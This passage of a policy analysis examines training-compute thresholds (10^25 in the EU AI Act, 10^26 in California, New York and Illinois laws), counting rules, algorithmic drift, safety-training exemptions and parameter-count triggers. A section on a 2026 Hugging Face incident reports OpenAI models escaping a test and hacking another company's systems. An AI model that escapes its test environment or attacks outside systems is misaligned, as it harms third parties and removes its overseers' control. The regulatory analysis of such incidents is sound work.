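Inference is the hardest gap in the threshold to close. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most economical amount of inference compute usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. They ask regulators to take inference into account but give no formula for doing so.

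Few companies could afford heavy inference for every customer. But someone who wants help with a single cyberattack needs only a few good answers, so the expense protects against misuse less than it appears to. A regulator would also struggle to decide whose inference to count. The provider doesn't know in advance how long customers will let a model run, and it has no control over this once it has released the weights. Testing a model's abilities at a generous inference setting seems more practical than adding expected inference to the training-compute total.

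### The Joint Research Centre's proposals

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025) is a study of the threshold that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, commissioned from outside experts. Its recommendations are not the Commission's position. Heim also co-wrote the Heim and Koessler paper.

They advise using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of ability over time. The ability reached with a given amount of compute changes, so a compute threshold won't mark the same ability for long, but it can still pick out the largest training runs if the Commission revises it regularly.

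They recommend counting all compute that directly changes the parameters of the released model by default, with exclusions only under clear criteria. This default is useful because it puts the burden on the developer to show why its technique should be excluded. If the law instead listed what counts, a developer could look for a technique that isn't on the list.

They also consider how a regulator could check the totals. It could compare the compute estimate based on hardware with the one based on the model's design, protect whistleblowers, and monitor large clusters of chips for undeclared training runs. An underestimate would pass the first check only if the developer misstated both its chip use and its model's size or data in a consistent way. A distilled model would pass without any misstatement, because both figures legally exclude the teacher's compute.

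They acknowledge that their evidence is limited in places. Of the companies making specialised reasoning models, only DeepSeek had published details of its training methods and compute, so they relied partly on informal conversations with employees at AI companies. They also say their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

### Accounting rules that are hard to game

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that a developer should count all the technical costs and compute that go into developing a model, not just those of the final training run. This includes failed attempts and the training of a distillation teacher. A narrower count lets a company move work into exempt activities.

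Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's V3, whose developers worked around the slow links of the H800 chip. DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million, but Casper and colleagues write that the true cost was much higher because that figure left out R1, a stronger model that V3 learned from.

Casper and colleagues would not count the compute behind resources that other people give away, because a developer often can't find out how much compute went into a free model, and anybody could use the same model. This exception alone would let a company release a half-finished model, download it again and count only the compute used to finish it. Casper and colleagues would therefore still count anything that the same developer had released recently, for example in the previous six months, and would treat formal partners as one developer.

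The table applies the different approaches to a hypothetical student model that took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, including the generation of its training data. Its teacher took 9 × 10^24 operations, and both totals are below the threshold.

| Accounting rule | Developer trained the teacher itself | Teacher is another company's free model |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 5 × 10^24, below | 5 × 10^24, below |
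| Casper and colleagues | 1.4 × 10^25, above | 5 × 10^24, below |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | up to 5 × 10^25, above | up to 5 × 10^25, above |

Casper and colleagues' method seems the best of these for discouraging evasion, because it counts compute that the developer chose to use. Pistillo and Villalobos's method is better for estimating the student's ability, which doesn't depend on who trained the teacher.

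The remaining principles come mostly from financial accounting. Developers may use reasonable estimates, but they must itemise their figures in a report that an auditor can check. Regulators should review the thresholds and the counting rules often, perhaps every three or six months. A law should also have a separate cost threshold, so that crossing either one is enough, whereas the presumption in Article 51 depends on compute alone. Data written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot, so with only one threshold a developer could choose the kind that keeps it under the line.

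An industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, had recommended leaving recomputation and discarded branches of development out of the compute count. Casper and colleagues regard these exclusions as loopholes. The Commission took a middle position. It excludes failed experiments and recomputation that only saves memory, but counts discarded synthetic data if the developer kept some of the batch.

### Why safety work should not count

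Casper and colleagues would exempt any activity whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from the training data, testing for national security risks, or training a model to refuse criminal requests.

Suppose the same developer, with compute at €4 million per 10^24 operations and compliance costs of €5 million, has trained a model with 9.8 × 10^24 operations. It would like to spend another 3 × 10^23 operations, at a cost of €1.2 million, on teaching the model to refuse criminal requests. If this safety training counts toward the threshold, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^25 and the developer also has to pay for compliance, so the rule raises the cost of the safety training from €1.2 million to €6.2 million. The developer can avoid the extra expense by skipping the safety training, or by doing it and cutting something else.

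The European Commission's guidelines only partly avoid discouraging safety work. They exempt evaluations and red-teaming from the compute count, so the threshold gives developers no reason to test less. But they ask providers to count any compute that directly changes the model's parameters, which on the plain wording includes training a model to refuse requests.

A wider exemption could let companies label ordinary improvements as safety work, because training that makes a model more obedient to its developer's rules can also make it better at following customers' instructions. Casper and colleagues call this "safetywashing", and would require an auditable justification that the work reduces risk without adding capability. Much real safety training might fail that test. Exempting safety training up to a small share of total training compute would be simpler, and would remove most of the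 penalty while leaving little room for abuse.

### Whether compute is good enough

Heim and Koessler recommend using a compute threshold as a first filter, but the EU's threshold goes further. A provider that crosses it takes on the full set of duties at once, and the model gets a closer look only if the provider contests its classification. Many of those duties consist of testing the model and assessing its risks, however, so the difference is smaller in practice than in law.

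In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues instead that compute thresholds in their current form are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Many techniques that improve a model add nothing to its training compute. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, adds that the threshold encourages providers to keep their models under it without necessarily making them less dangerous.

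Neither side thinks compute measures danger well. Erben and colleagues write that pretraining compute has become less correlated with capability, and the Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy". The two sides disagree about whether a better measure is available before a model exists. Erben and colleagues compared compute with other measures and concluded that the others do worse on the qualities a regulator needs, such as being measurable in advance and open to outside checks.

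Hooker's criticism is strongest against relying on compute after training, when a regulator could test the model directly. Before training, a rough number is better than none. It would make sense for the EU to keep 10^25, or a higher figure, as the trigger for early notification and security duties, and to base later duties on test results.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that training-compute thresholds will stop working as a way to govern AI if companies improve their systems mainly by using more inference after release, because the training total won't reflect the added ability. Ord considers the consequences less clear when a laboratory uses inference during training, for instance to generate data to train the next model.

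The EU's counting rules handle the second case much better. The compute used to generate a model's private synthetic data counts towards its total, including compute used on rejected samples, so the total still rises when a developer moves from training on existing text to generating its own. Compute used for inference after release does not count. How much this weakens the threshold depends on how far extra inference can substitute for training, and Pistillo and Villalobos's estimates suggest that it can replace a lot of training in mathematics and coding.

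### Pressure to move the number

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which lets it adjust details of a law without new legislation. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient.

If the threshold is meant to catch dangerous models, cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies cross it, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because smaller runs become more capable. If better methods keep doubling the effect of compute every nine months, then after three years a developer will need only about 6 × 10^23 operations to match what once took 10^25.

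The Act favours raising the threshold, since high-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, and the Commission does not consider them a fixed level. That makes sense for a rule meant to cover a handful of leading companies, but less sense for preventing misuse, because a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2024 is just as useful for that purpose after a stronger one appears.

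France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* for the regulatory news service MLex. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, among other experts, also supported a revision. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, the Commission had not committed to a new threshold.

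The EU did amend the AI Act that summer, through the Digital Omnibus package. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibited uses and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Article 51 did not change, and the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the figure of 10^25.

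### How many models, and whether anyone has ducked

Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models over the threshold at the end of 2024, close to the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues recommend. But in April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predicted that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and found that it would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This threshold would correct for drift automatically, but developers could not be certain before training whether it would cover their models, since a rival might announce a larger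 run in the meantime.

No developer has publicly acknowledged keeping a model at or under 10^25 operations to avoid the AI Act, and no published study has found a cluster of models there. This is weak evidence that nobody has done it, because companies rarely publish their training compute and outsiders' estimates can be badly wrong. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that estimates for its Claude models had typically been too high. Economists could sort Japanese cars into 10 kg bins, but a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 operations might actually be well above the threshold.

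The Commission isn't much better placed. Providers above the threshold have to send it their figures, but those below don't, so it sees only one side of the notch. It can request the missing figures, though. The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers with systemic-risk models received additional questions. To look for bunching, the AI Office would have to ask the other providers how much compute they had used and how they had counted it.

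## The 10^26 threshold in American AI laws and bills

American lawmakers have set their threshold for the most powerful AI models at 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the EU's figure. The number comes from a 2023 executive order, issued when no model on the market had reached it, and three states have since written it into law. Since 2023, developers have learned to train far more capable models with the same amount of compute. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept these models under the threshold to escape regulation, so the American threshold is mainly a case of drift.

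### How one number spread

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This threshold applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined which models companies had to report, and the order told the Secretary to update that definition regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had replaced the threshold.

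The Center for Data Innovation's August 2026 article *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* finds no strong technical basis for the 10^26 threshold. The threshold was about five times the compute used for GPT-4, so in 2023 it seems to have marked the next generation of models rather than any known level of danger.

California's legislature used the same number in SB 1047, a safety bill it passed in 2024. The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could have set new compute thresholds by regulation. If the agency did nothing, the original definition would have stayed in force, according to the text in ETO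 AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

The $100 million condition would have raised the threshold without any decision by the agency. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26, so a developer would have reached 10^26 operations well before spending $100 million. If the number of operations a dollar buys doubled every two years, the effective threshold would have risen to about 5.7 × 10^26 after four years. That would have protected small companies, but it would also have exempted increasingly capable models.

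Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because he thought a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies afterwards. For example, a model that takes 7 × 10^25 operations to pretrain and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10^26, although neither stage would exceed it alone. SB 53's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

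The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update its definition of covered developers by regulation to keep up with technology, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them.

New York's RAISE Act originally combined the 10^26 figure with a $100 million cost condition and covered models distilled from frontier models, which the EU's count largely misses. In March 2026 the legislature removed both features and adopted California's wording. Illinois followed with SB 315, which closely mirrors the other two laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026) but also requires large developers to hire independent auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws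 Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this shared framework as the basis for a de facto national standard.

| Instrument | What counts towards 10^26 | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 (revoked 2025) | Training; unclear on fine-tuning | Secretary of Commerce |
| California SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Training that also cost over $100 million; a separate limit for fine-tuned models | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 |
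| California SB 53, 2025 | Training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Legislature |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Legislature |

Congress may add a federal threshold. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which has the same 10^26 definition. The draft would build on the states' framework, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Trahan has since put forward a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would not override stronger state laws, as the publication Transformer reported in December 2026. The state thresholds would therefore still matter if that bill passed.

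The 10^26 threshold stayed the same from 2023 to 2026 but became harder to change. A cabinet secretary could have replaced the original figure at any time, whereas changing California's now requires a new act of the legislature.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to figures Kaplan published on 4 December 2026 in an article about whether each AI company could use pretraining loss to limit its own models. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress, meaning better designs and training methods rather than more computation, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

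The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) summarises posts on X from the same day by Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic. He argued that a rule with 10^26 as its only test may miss some strong models, and that regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. He acknowledged that publishing the information would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage.

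According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so if Anthropic had reported pretraining alone, some of these models might still have crossed California's threshold.

It is less surprising than it sounds that most of Anthropic's models are under the threshold, because a company that releases several models a year makes some of them small and cheap. More importantly, some models under the threshold advanced the frontier, and Anthropic has not identified them. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong about the cost of training, guessed in reply to backslashN that they include several of the Opus models, and that the larger Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26. Nesov had previously guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series.

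Nesov attributes part of the overestimate to the number of bits per number used in training. The state laws count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, whereas the score used for American export controls on chips multiplies speed by the number of bits. According to Nesov, Nvidia's new Rubin chips run 8-bit operations about 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones, compared with about twice as fast on older chips. Training in 16-bit on the same Rubin chips for the same time would therefore count as less than a quarter as many operations as training in 8-bit. A developer near the threshold could use 16-bit training to stay below it, and outsiders who know only how many chips a company used can misestimate its operations by a factor of about 4.4.

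If Nesov is right about the largest models, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53, because training one frontier model is enough to qualify. But the law requires a transparency report only for each new frontier model, so Anthropic's models below the 10^26 threshold don't require one, even if they are better than competitors' models that do.

The disclosure shows that the threshold is out of date, but it doesn't show that anyone has avoided it. Anthropic had other reasons to use less compute, since efficient training saves money and frees chips for research and for serving customers. The models also don't seem to cluster just under the threshold, because Kaplan wrote that in many cases they used "considerably less". Anthropic has even asked lawmakers to lower the threshold so that it covers more of the company's own models.

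### The arithmetic of drift

The speed of drift depends on how fast training methods improve. If methods become g times as efficient each year, the compute needed after t years to match what 10^26 operations buy today is

compute needed = 10^26 ÷ g^t

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, one year after a model is trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could train an equally capable one with 10^26 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10^25. The older estimate, that better methods double the effect of compute every nine months, implies a gain of about 2.5 times a year. The table shows both.

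| Years later | Compute needed, at sixfold a year | Compute needed, at a doubling every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

Almost two years passed between Biden's order and Newsom's signature on SB 53. In that time, the compute needed for a given level of ability fell to about a thirtieth at the faster rate and about a sixth at the slower one. California adopted the same threshold as the order, but a model trained with that much compute was by then much more capable.

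These figures are rough because some improvements help mostly at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with an invented example. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, might make a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. So a gain measured on the largest runs overstates what a smaller developer gets. Suppose new methods make a run of 10^26 operations six times as effective, but a run of 2 × 10^25 only five times. Matching the old 10^26 model would then take 2 × 10^25 operations, not 1.7 × 10^25. The compute needed to match a given model would still fall, but somewhat more slowly than the formula implies.

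McCandlish expects drift to speed up as AI does more of the research into better algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger. That would be a serious problem for plans that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN raises this problem for a plan that would let companies publish algorithmic advances on the grounds that only monitored clusters would be big enough to use them.

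The threshold also drifts in the other direction, covering more models as companies spend more on training and each dollar buys more computing. The Center for Data Innovation, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26, in February 2025, and that roughly 30 notable models will have passed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Those projections depend on outsiders' estimates of training compute, which were too high for Claude, so the real numbers may be lower. Even so, the threshold can miss an efficient developer's best model while covering a less efficient developer's ordinary one.

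### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California officials, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish gave the incident as an example of what the compute threshold had missed and, according to IT之家's summary, blamed reliance on the 10^26 figure alone.

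Two tests in SB 53 could have excluded the hack from its reporting requirement. The requirement covers only incidents involving a frontier model, so it excludes any model trained with less than 10^26 operations, whatever the model does. The incident must also be serious enough. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards counts if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in to another company's computers that injured nobody could easily not be serious enough.

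If the compute test was the obstacle, lowering the threshold would bring similar incidents under the law, but if the seriousness test was, OpenAI would have had nothing to report however much compute it used to train the model. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047, which suggests that the obstacle was seriousness. That bill had the same 10^26 threshold, with a cost condition that made it narrower, but it would have required reports of a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of serious harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. McCandlish may still be right that the compute threshold also excluded the models.

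The hack increased political support for stricter rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. Moses (2026) describes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* how Newsom ordered state agencies in September to draft recommendations on mandatory independent checks, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting.

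The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing at every stage from training to release, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. If the legislature adopts standards that cover every developer, the 10^26 threshold will matter less, because developers below it will have duties too.

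### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large AI developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and so has more models between the two thresholds. This is a guess, since Anthropic cannot see its competitors' data. That expectation makes the proposal look less like an attempt to burden rivals, although a company of Anthropic's size can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a small one.

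At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a tenth in about 15 months. A model trained with 10^25 operations in December 2026 would therefore be about as capable as one trained with 10^26 when Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic's proposal would roughly restore the law's original reach, but the same problem would return 15 months later. At the slower rate, it would return after about two and a half years.

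The proposal met opposition when a bill that Anthropic had drafted began circulating in Congress. David Sacks, the investor President Trump had appointed as AI adviser, wrote on X in October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the opening of the post.

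Sacks is right about the direction of prices. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and if prices halve every two years it will cost less than $2 million by 2028. Many start-ups can raise that much. But the same trend undermines the 10^26 threshold, which Sacks would presumably prefer to keep. At that rate, in six to seven years a run of 10^26 operations will cost what a run of 10^25 costs now.

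Whether the lower threshold would burden start-ups depends mostly on what other tests lawmakers combine it with. Under California's law, a start-up that crossed the compute threshold with little revenue would avoid the strictest duties. Anthropic's recommendation, as McCandlish describes it, is also limited to large developers. A company that met both the compute and size tests would not stay small or new for long. Sacks's argument is much stronger against a federal bill that bases duties on compute alone.

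### A definition that moves

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to replace the fixed threshold with a definition that changes as technology does. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would write the definition in consultation with industry, base it on the abilities that make models dangerous, and update it regularly. The Center for Data Innovation's article cites the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities as a partial precedent.

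Lawmakers who want to update the definition over time must decide what it should keep covering. The compute figure has to fall by a factor of 2.5 to 6 each year if the law is to cover every model above a certain level of danger, but it has to rise as training runs grow if the law is to cover only the few leading companies. Anthropic's proposal lowers the figure. The Center for Data Innovation wants to limit the category to "the relatively small number of models" that warrant special rules. That would probably mean raising the figure or replacing compute with criteria that an older model could eventually stop meeting.

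A fixed level of danger seems the better choice for preventing misuse, as it did with the EU's threshold. But the list of covered models then grows every year and eventually includes ones that a small company can train. Defences may improve in the meantime and justify raising the level again, but an agency would have to judge that, since it can't be calculated with a formula.

A definition based on ability also lacks the early warning that compute provides. To keep that warning, the agency could use a compute threshold and lower it on a schedule announced in advance, for example by half each year. That rate would be slower than either estimate of drift, so the threshold would still go out of date, but developers would know the rule for a model they planned to train next year. The agency could correct the rate as measurements improved.

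### What the old line still does

Some defenders of thresholds accept that the number is arbitrary. In comments on California's frontier AI report, the Institute for Law & AI argues that most characteristics are continuous and that nothing special happens at a particular number, yet governments use thresholds in every other field. It thinks thresholds help keep rules proportionate and narrow, but accepts that compute thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete and recommends updating them.

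The 10^26 threshold still spares small developers, who cannot afford a training run that size and so don't need a lawyer to find out whether the law applies. Third Way, a think tank, argues that the most pressing question is how to cover the most worrying capabilities without hampering development, rather than which definition is technically correct. The threshold has worked well at avoiding hampering development.

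The 10^26 threshold may also still cover the strongest models. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods discovered since then are about three times as efficient. If so, matching Fable 5.0 now would take about 10^26 operations. These guesses are loose, but they are consistent with a frontier where the largest models exceed the threshold and the next tier, which is often nearly as capable, now falls below it.

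How much harm that does depends on the law's purpose. The state laws mostly require developers to disclose information, and AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Because these duties are light, covering a model unnecessarily imposes little burden. Missing one is more serious, because SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about risks for later policy to use, as Singer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*. If a developer trains a frontier model efficiently enough to stay below the threshold, the state loses that evidence. This favours a lower threshold as long as the duties stay light and the revenue condition keeps small companies out.

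California's Department of Technology has to deliver its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Anthropic's disclosure.

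## Parameter counts and modality as triggers

President Biden's 2023 order, the source of the American 10^26 compute threshold, also used two attributes that California left out when it adopted the number. The order defined the models of concern partly by parameter count, and it set a much lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The EU's AI Act also mentions parameters, and the Commission considers a model's modality when deciding whether the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply at all.

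### A billion, or tens of billions

The order (Federal Register, 2023) addressed "dual-use foundation models", meaning general models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Its definition required that such a model "contains at least tens of billions of parameters", so a model with nine billion fell outside it regardless of its capabilities. The wording was too vague, though, to give developers an exact number to stay under. The count probably mattered little in practice, because the interim reporting rule covered "any model" above the compute thresholds.

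The AI Act uses the number of parameters in two places to help classify models. Under Recital 98, which the European Commission quotes in its guidance, models with "at least a billion of parameters" that were trained on a large amount of data without human labels "should be considered to display significant generality", which would make them general-purpose models. A recital explains a law but is not binding by itself. Annex XIII, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the number of parameters first among the factors the Commission must consider before designating a model as a systemic risk, but gives no figure for it.

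### Why the count is easy to change

Developers once improved their models mostly by making them bigger, so the number of parameters was a fair guide to ability. But in 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the company's earlier Gopher model, with 280 billion, using about the same training compute. Chinchilla did better because it was trained on more than four times as much text. A developer with a fixed compute budget can therefore cut the parameters by three-quarters and use the compute saved to train on more text.

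The European Commission's 2025 guidelines list eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters. One language model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, took 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train. Another, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, took 7.5 × 10^22. A rule that applied above one billion parameters would cover only the second model, although the first took about 1.7 times as much computation to train.

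The count is even less informative for a mixture of experts, the design that uses only part of the model for each token. The developer divides many of the parameters into blocks called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. Such a model has a total parameter count and a much smaller active count. Developers have published both figures for these four models, whose weights anyone can download:

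| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Memory at 16 bits per parameter | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, 2025) | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 234 GB | 59 GB |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, 2025) | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 42 GB | 11 GB |

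Neither the recital nor the order specifies whether it means total parameters or active parameters (those used for each token), though the ordinary reading is the total. By total count, gpt-oss-120b is about five times the size of a dense model (one that uses every parameter for every token) with 24 billion parameters, but the dense model does nearly five times as much arithmetic per token. If a law counted active parameters instead, gpt-oss-120b would fall below "tens of billions", and a developer could lower the count further by dividing the model into smaller experts and using fewer at a time.

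The choice between total and active parameters can also determine whether a model crosses a compute threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying that by six and by the total number of parameters, as in the Commission's formula, gives 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Using active parameters, which gives a figure closer to the arithmetic the chips did, yields 3.3 × 10^24, below the threshold. The Commission offers the formula only for dense models, so the developer of a mixture-of-experts model has to work out its own estimate.

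A parameter count can also mislead because it doesn't reflect numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each parameter. Lower precision reduces the memory a model needs without changing its parameter count. At 16 bits per parameter, gpt-oss-120b would need several AI chips to hold it. OpenAI released it with most of its parameters stored in about four bits each, so it fits on one chip with 80 GB of memory. If a regulator worries that anyone who downloads a model can run it, the memory it needs is more relevant than its parameter count.

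A developer can also trade precision against parameter count. About 60 GB of memory can hold 117 billion parameters at four bits or 30 billion at 16 bits. The larger model is usually more capable, but a limit on parameters would favour the smaller one.

A developer can also reuse parameters. Google's ALBERT, a 2019 language model derived from BERT, applied the same layer repeatedly. Its base version had 12 million parameters, compared with 108 million for BERT's, and scored only slightly worse on average. A company that wanted a low count for legal reasons could do the same, though its model would perform somewhat worse for the same amount of computation. Google reused parameters to save memory, and developers use mixtures of experts to save arithmetic, so these designs are examples of drift in the parameter count rather than gaming.

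### The Commission's test for a general-purpose model

The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text. The Commission used compute rather than applying the billion-parameter figure directly because compute combines the number of parameters with the amount of training data. It chose 10^23 because models with about a billion parameters typically take that much. The law firm Freshfields notes that the draft had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its smaller example models, built by academics and non-profits for research, were unrepresentative.

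Parameter counts don't convert exactly to training compute. A model with a billion parameters needs about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 operations, so one trained on five trillion would fall well short of the threshold, although Recital 98 would arguably cover it. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that reached the threshold, and another 126 that might have.

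The provider of a model just over the 10^23 threshold has much lighter duties than the provider of one classed as a systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of this. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Staying under 10^23 therefore saves a provider little, at least if it already keeps good records.

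### Large models that count as narrow

The Commission lists language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other modality gives such a wide range of abilities. It considers image and video models usually narrower, but flexible enough to include if they work from text prompts.

The guidelines then describe eight models that are not general-purpose even though each took 10^24 operations to train, ten times the threshold. Two fail the modality test: a model that only plays chess or video games, and one that only predicts weather or other physical systems. The other six pass both parts of the test, according to the Commission, but can do only a narrow set of tasks:

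- turning speech into text
- turning text into speech
- increasing the resolution of images
- filling in damaged or missing parts of images
- composing music from prompts that include lyrics
- making sound effects, with speech too poor to hold together over a short conversation

The Commission's reasoning about the two image tools is loose. It says that they meet the modality test because they can generate images, but the test covers only images made from text, and a model that sharpens photographs starts from a photograph. The result would be the same whether or not the tools met the test.

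The exemption depends on what a model can do, not on what its maker calls it. This makes it harder to evade than the American exemption for gaming chips, which depends partly on how a company markets them. If a company builds a transcription model from a chatbot and the model can still answer questions, selling it as a transcription tool does not make it narrow. Removing the other abilities would make it narrow, so doing that would not be evading the rule.

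The guidelines don't say how many tasks a model must perform, or how well, to count as general. The Commission may use benchmarks for this in future. Until then, the Commission and a provider could reasonably disagree about whether a model that writes excellent code but mediocre prose is general, especially since the Commission counts code as text.

A company could also try to divide a product between models. Suppose it trains one model with 10^24 operations to make video from a still image, and a smaller model with 5 × 10^22 operations to make the still image from a text prompt. Together they turn text into video, but on the literal wording neither meets the Commission's test, because the large model doesn't work from text and the small one is under the compute threshold. The test is only indicative, though, so the Commission can still treat a model that fails it as general-purpose if the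 model is in fact general.

### Biological sequences and the word "primarily"

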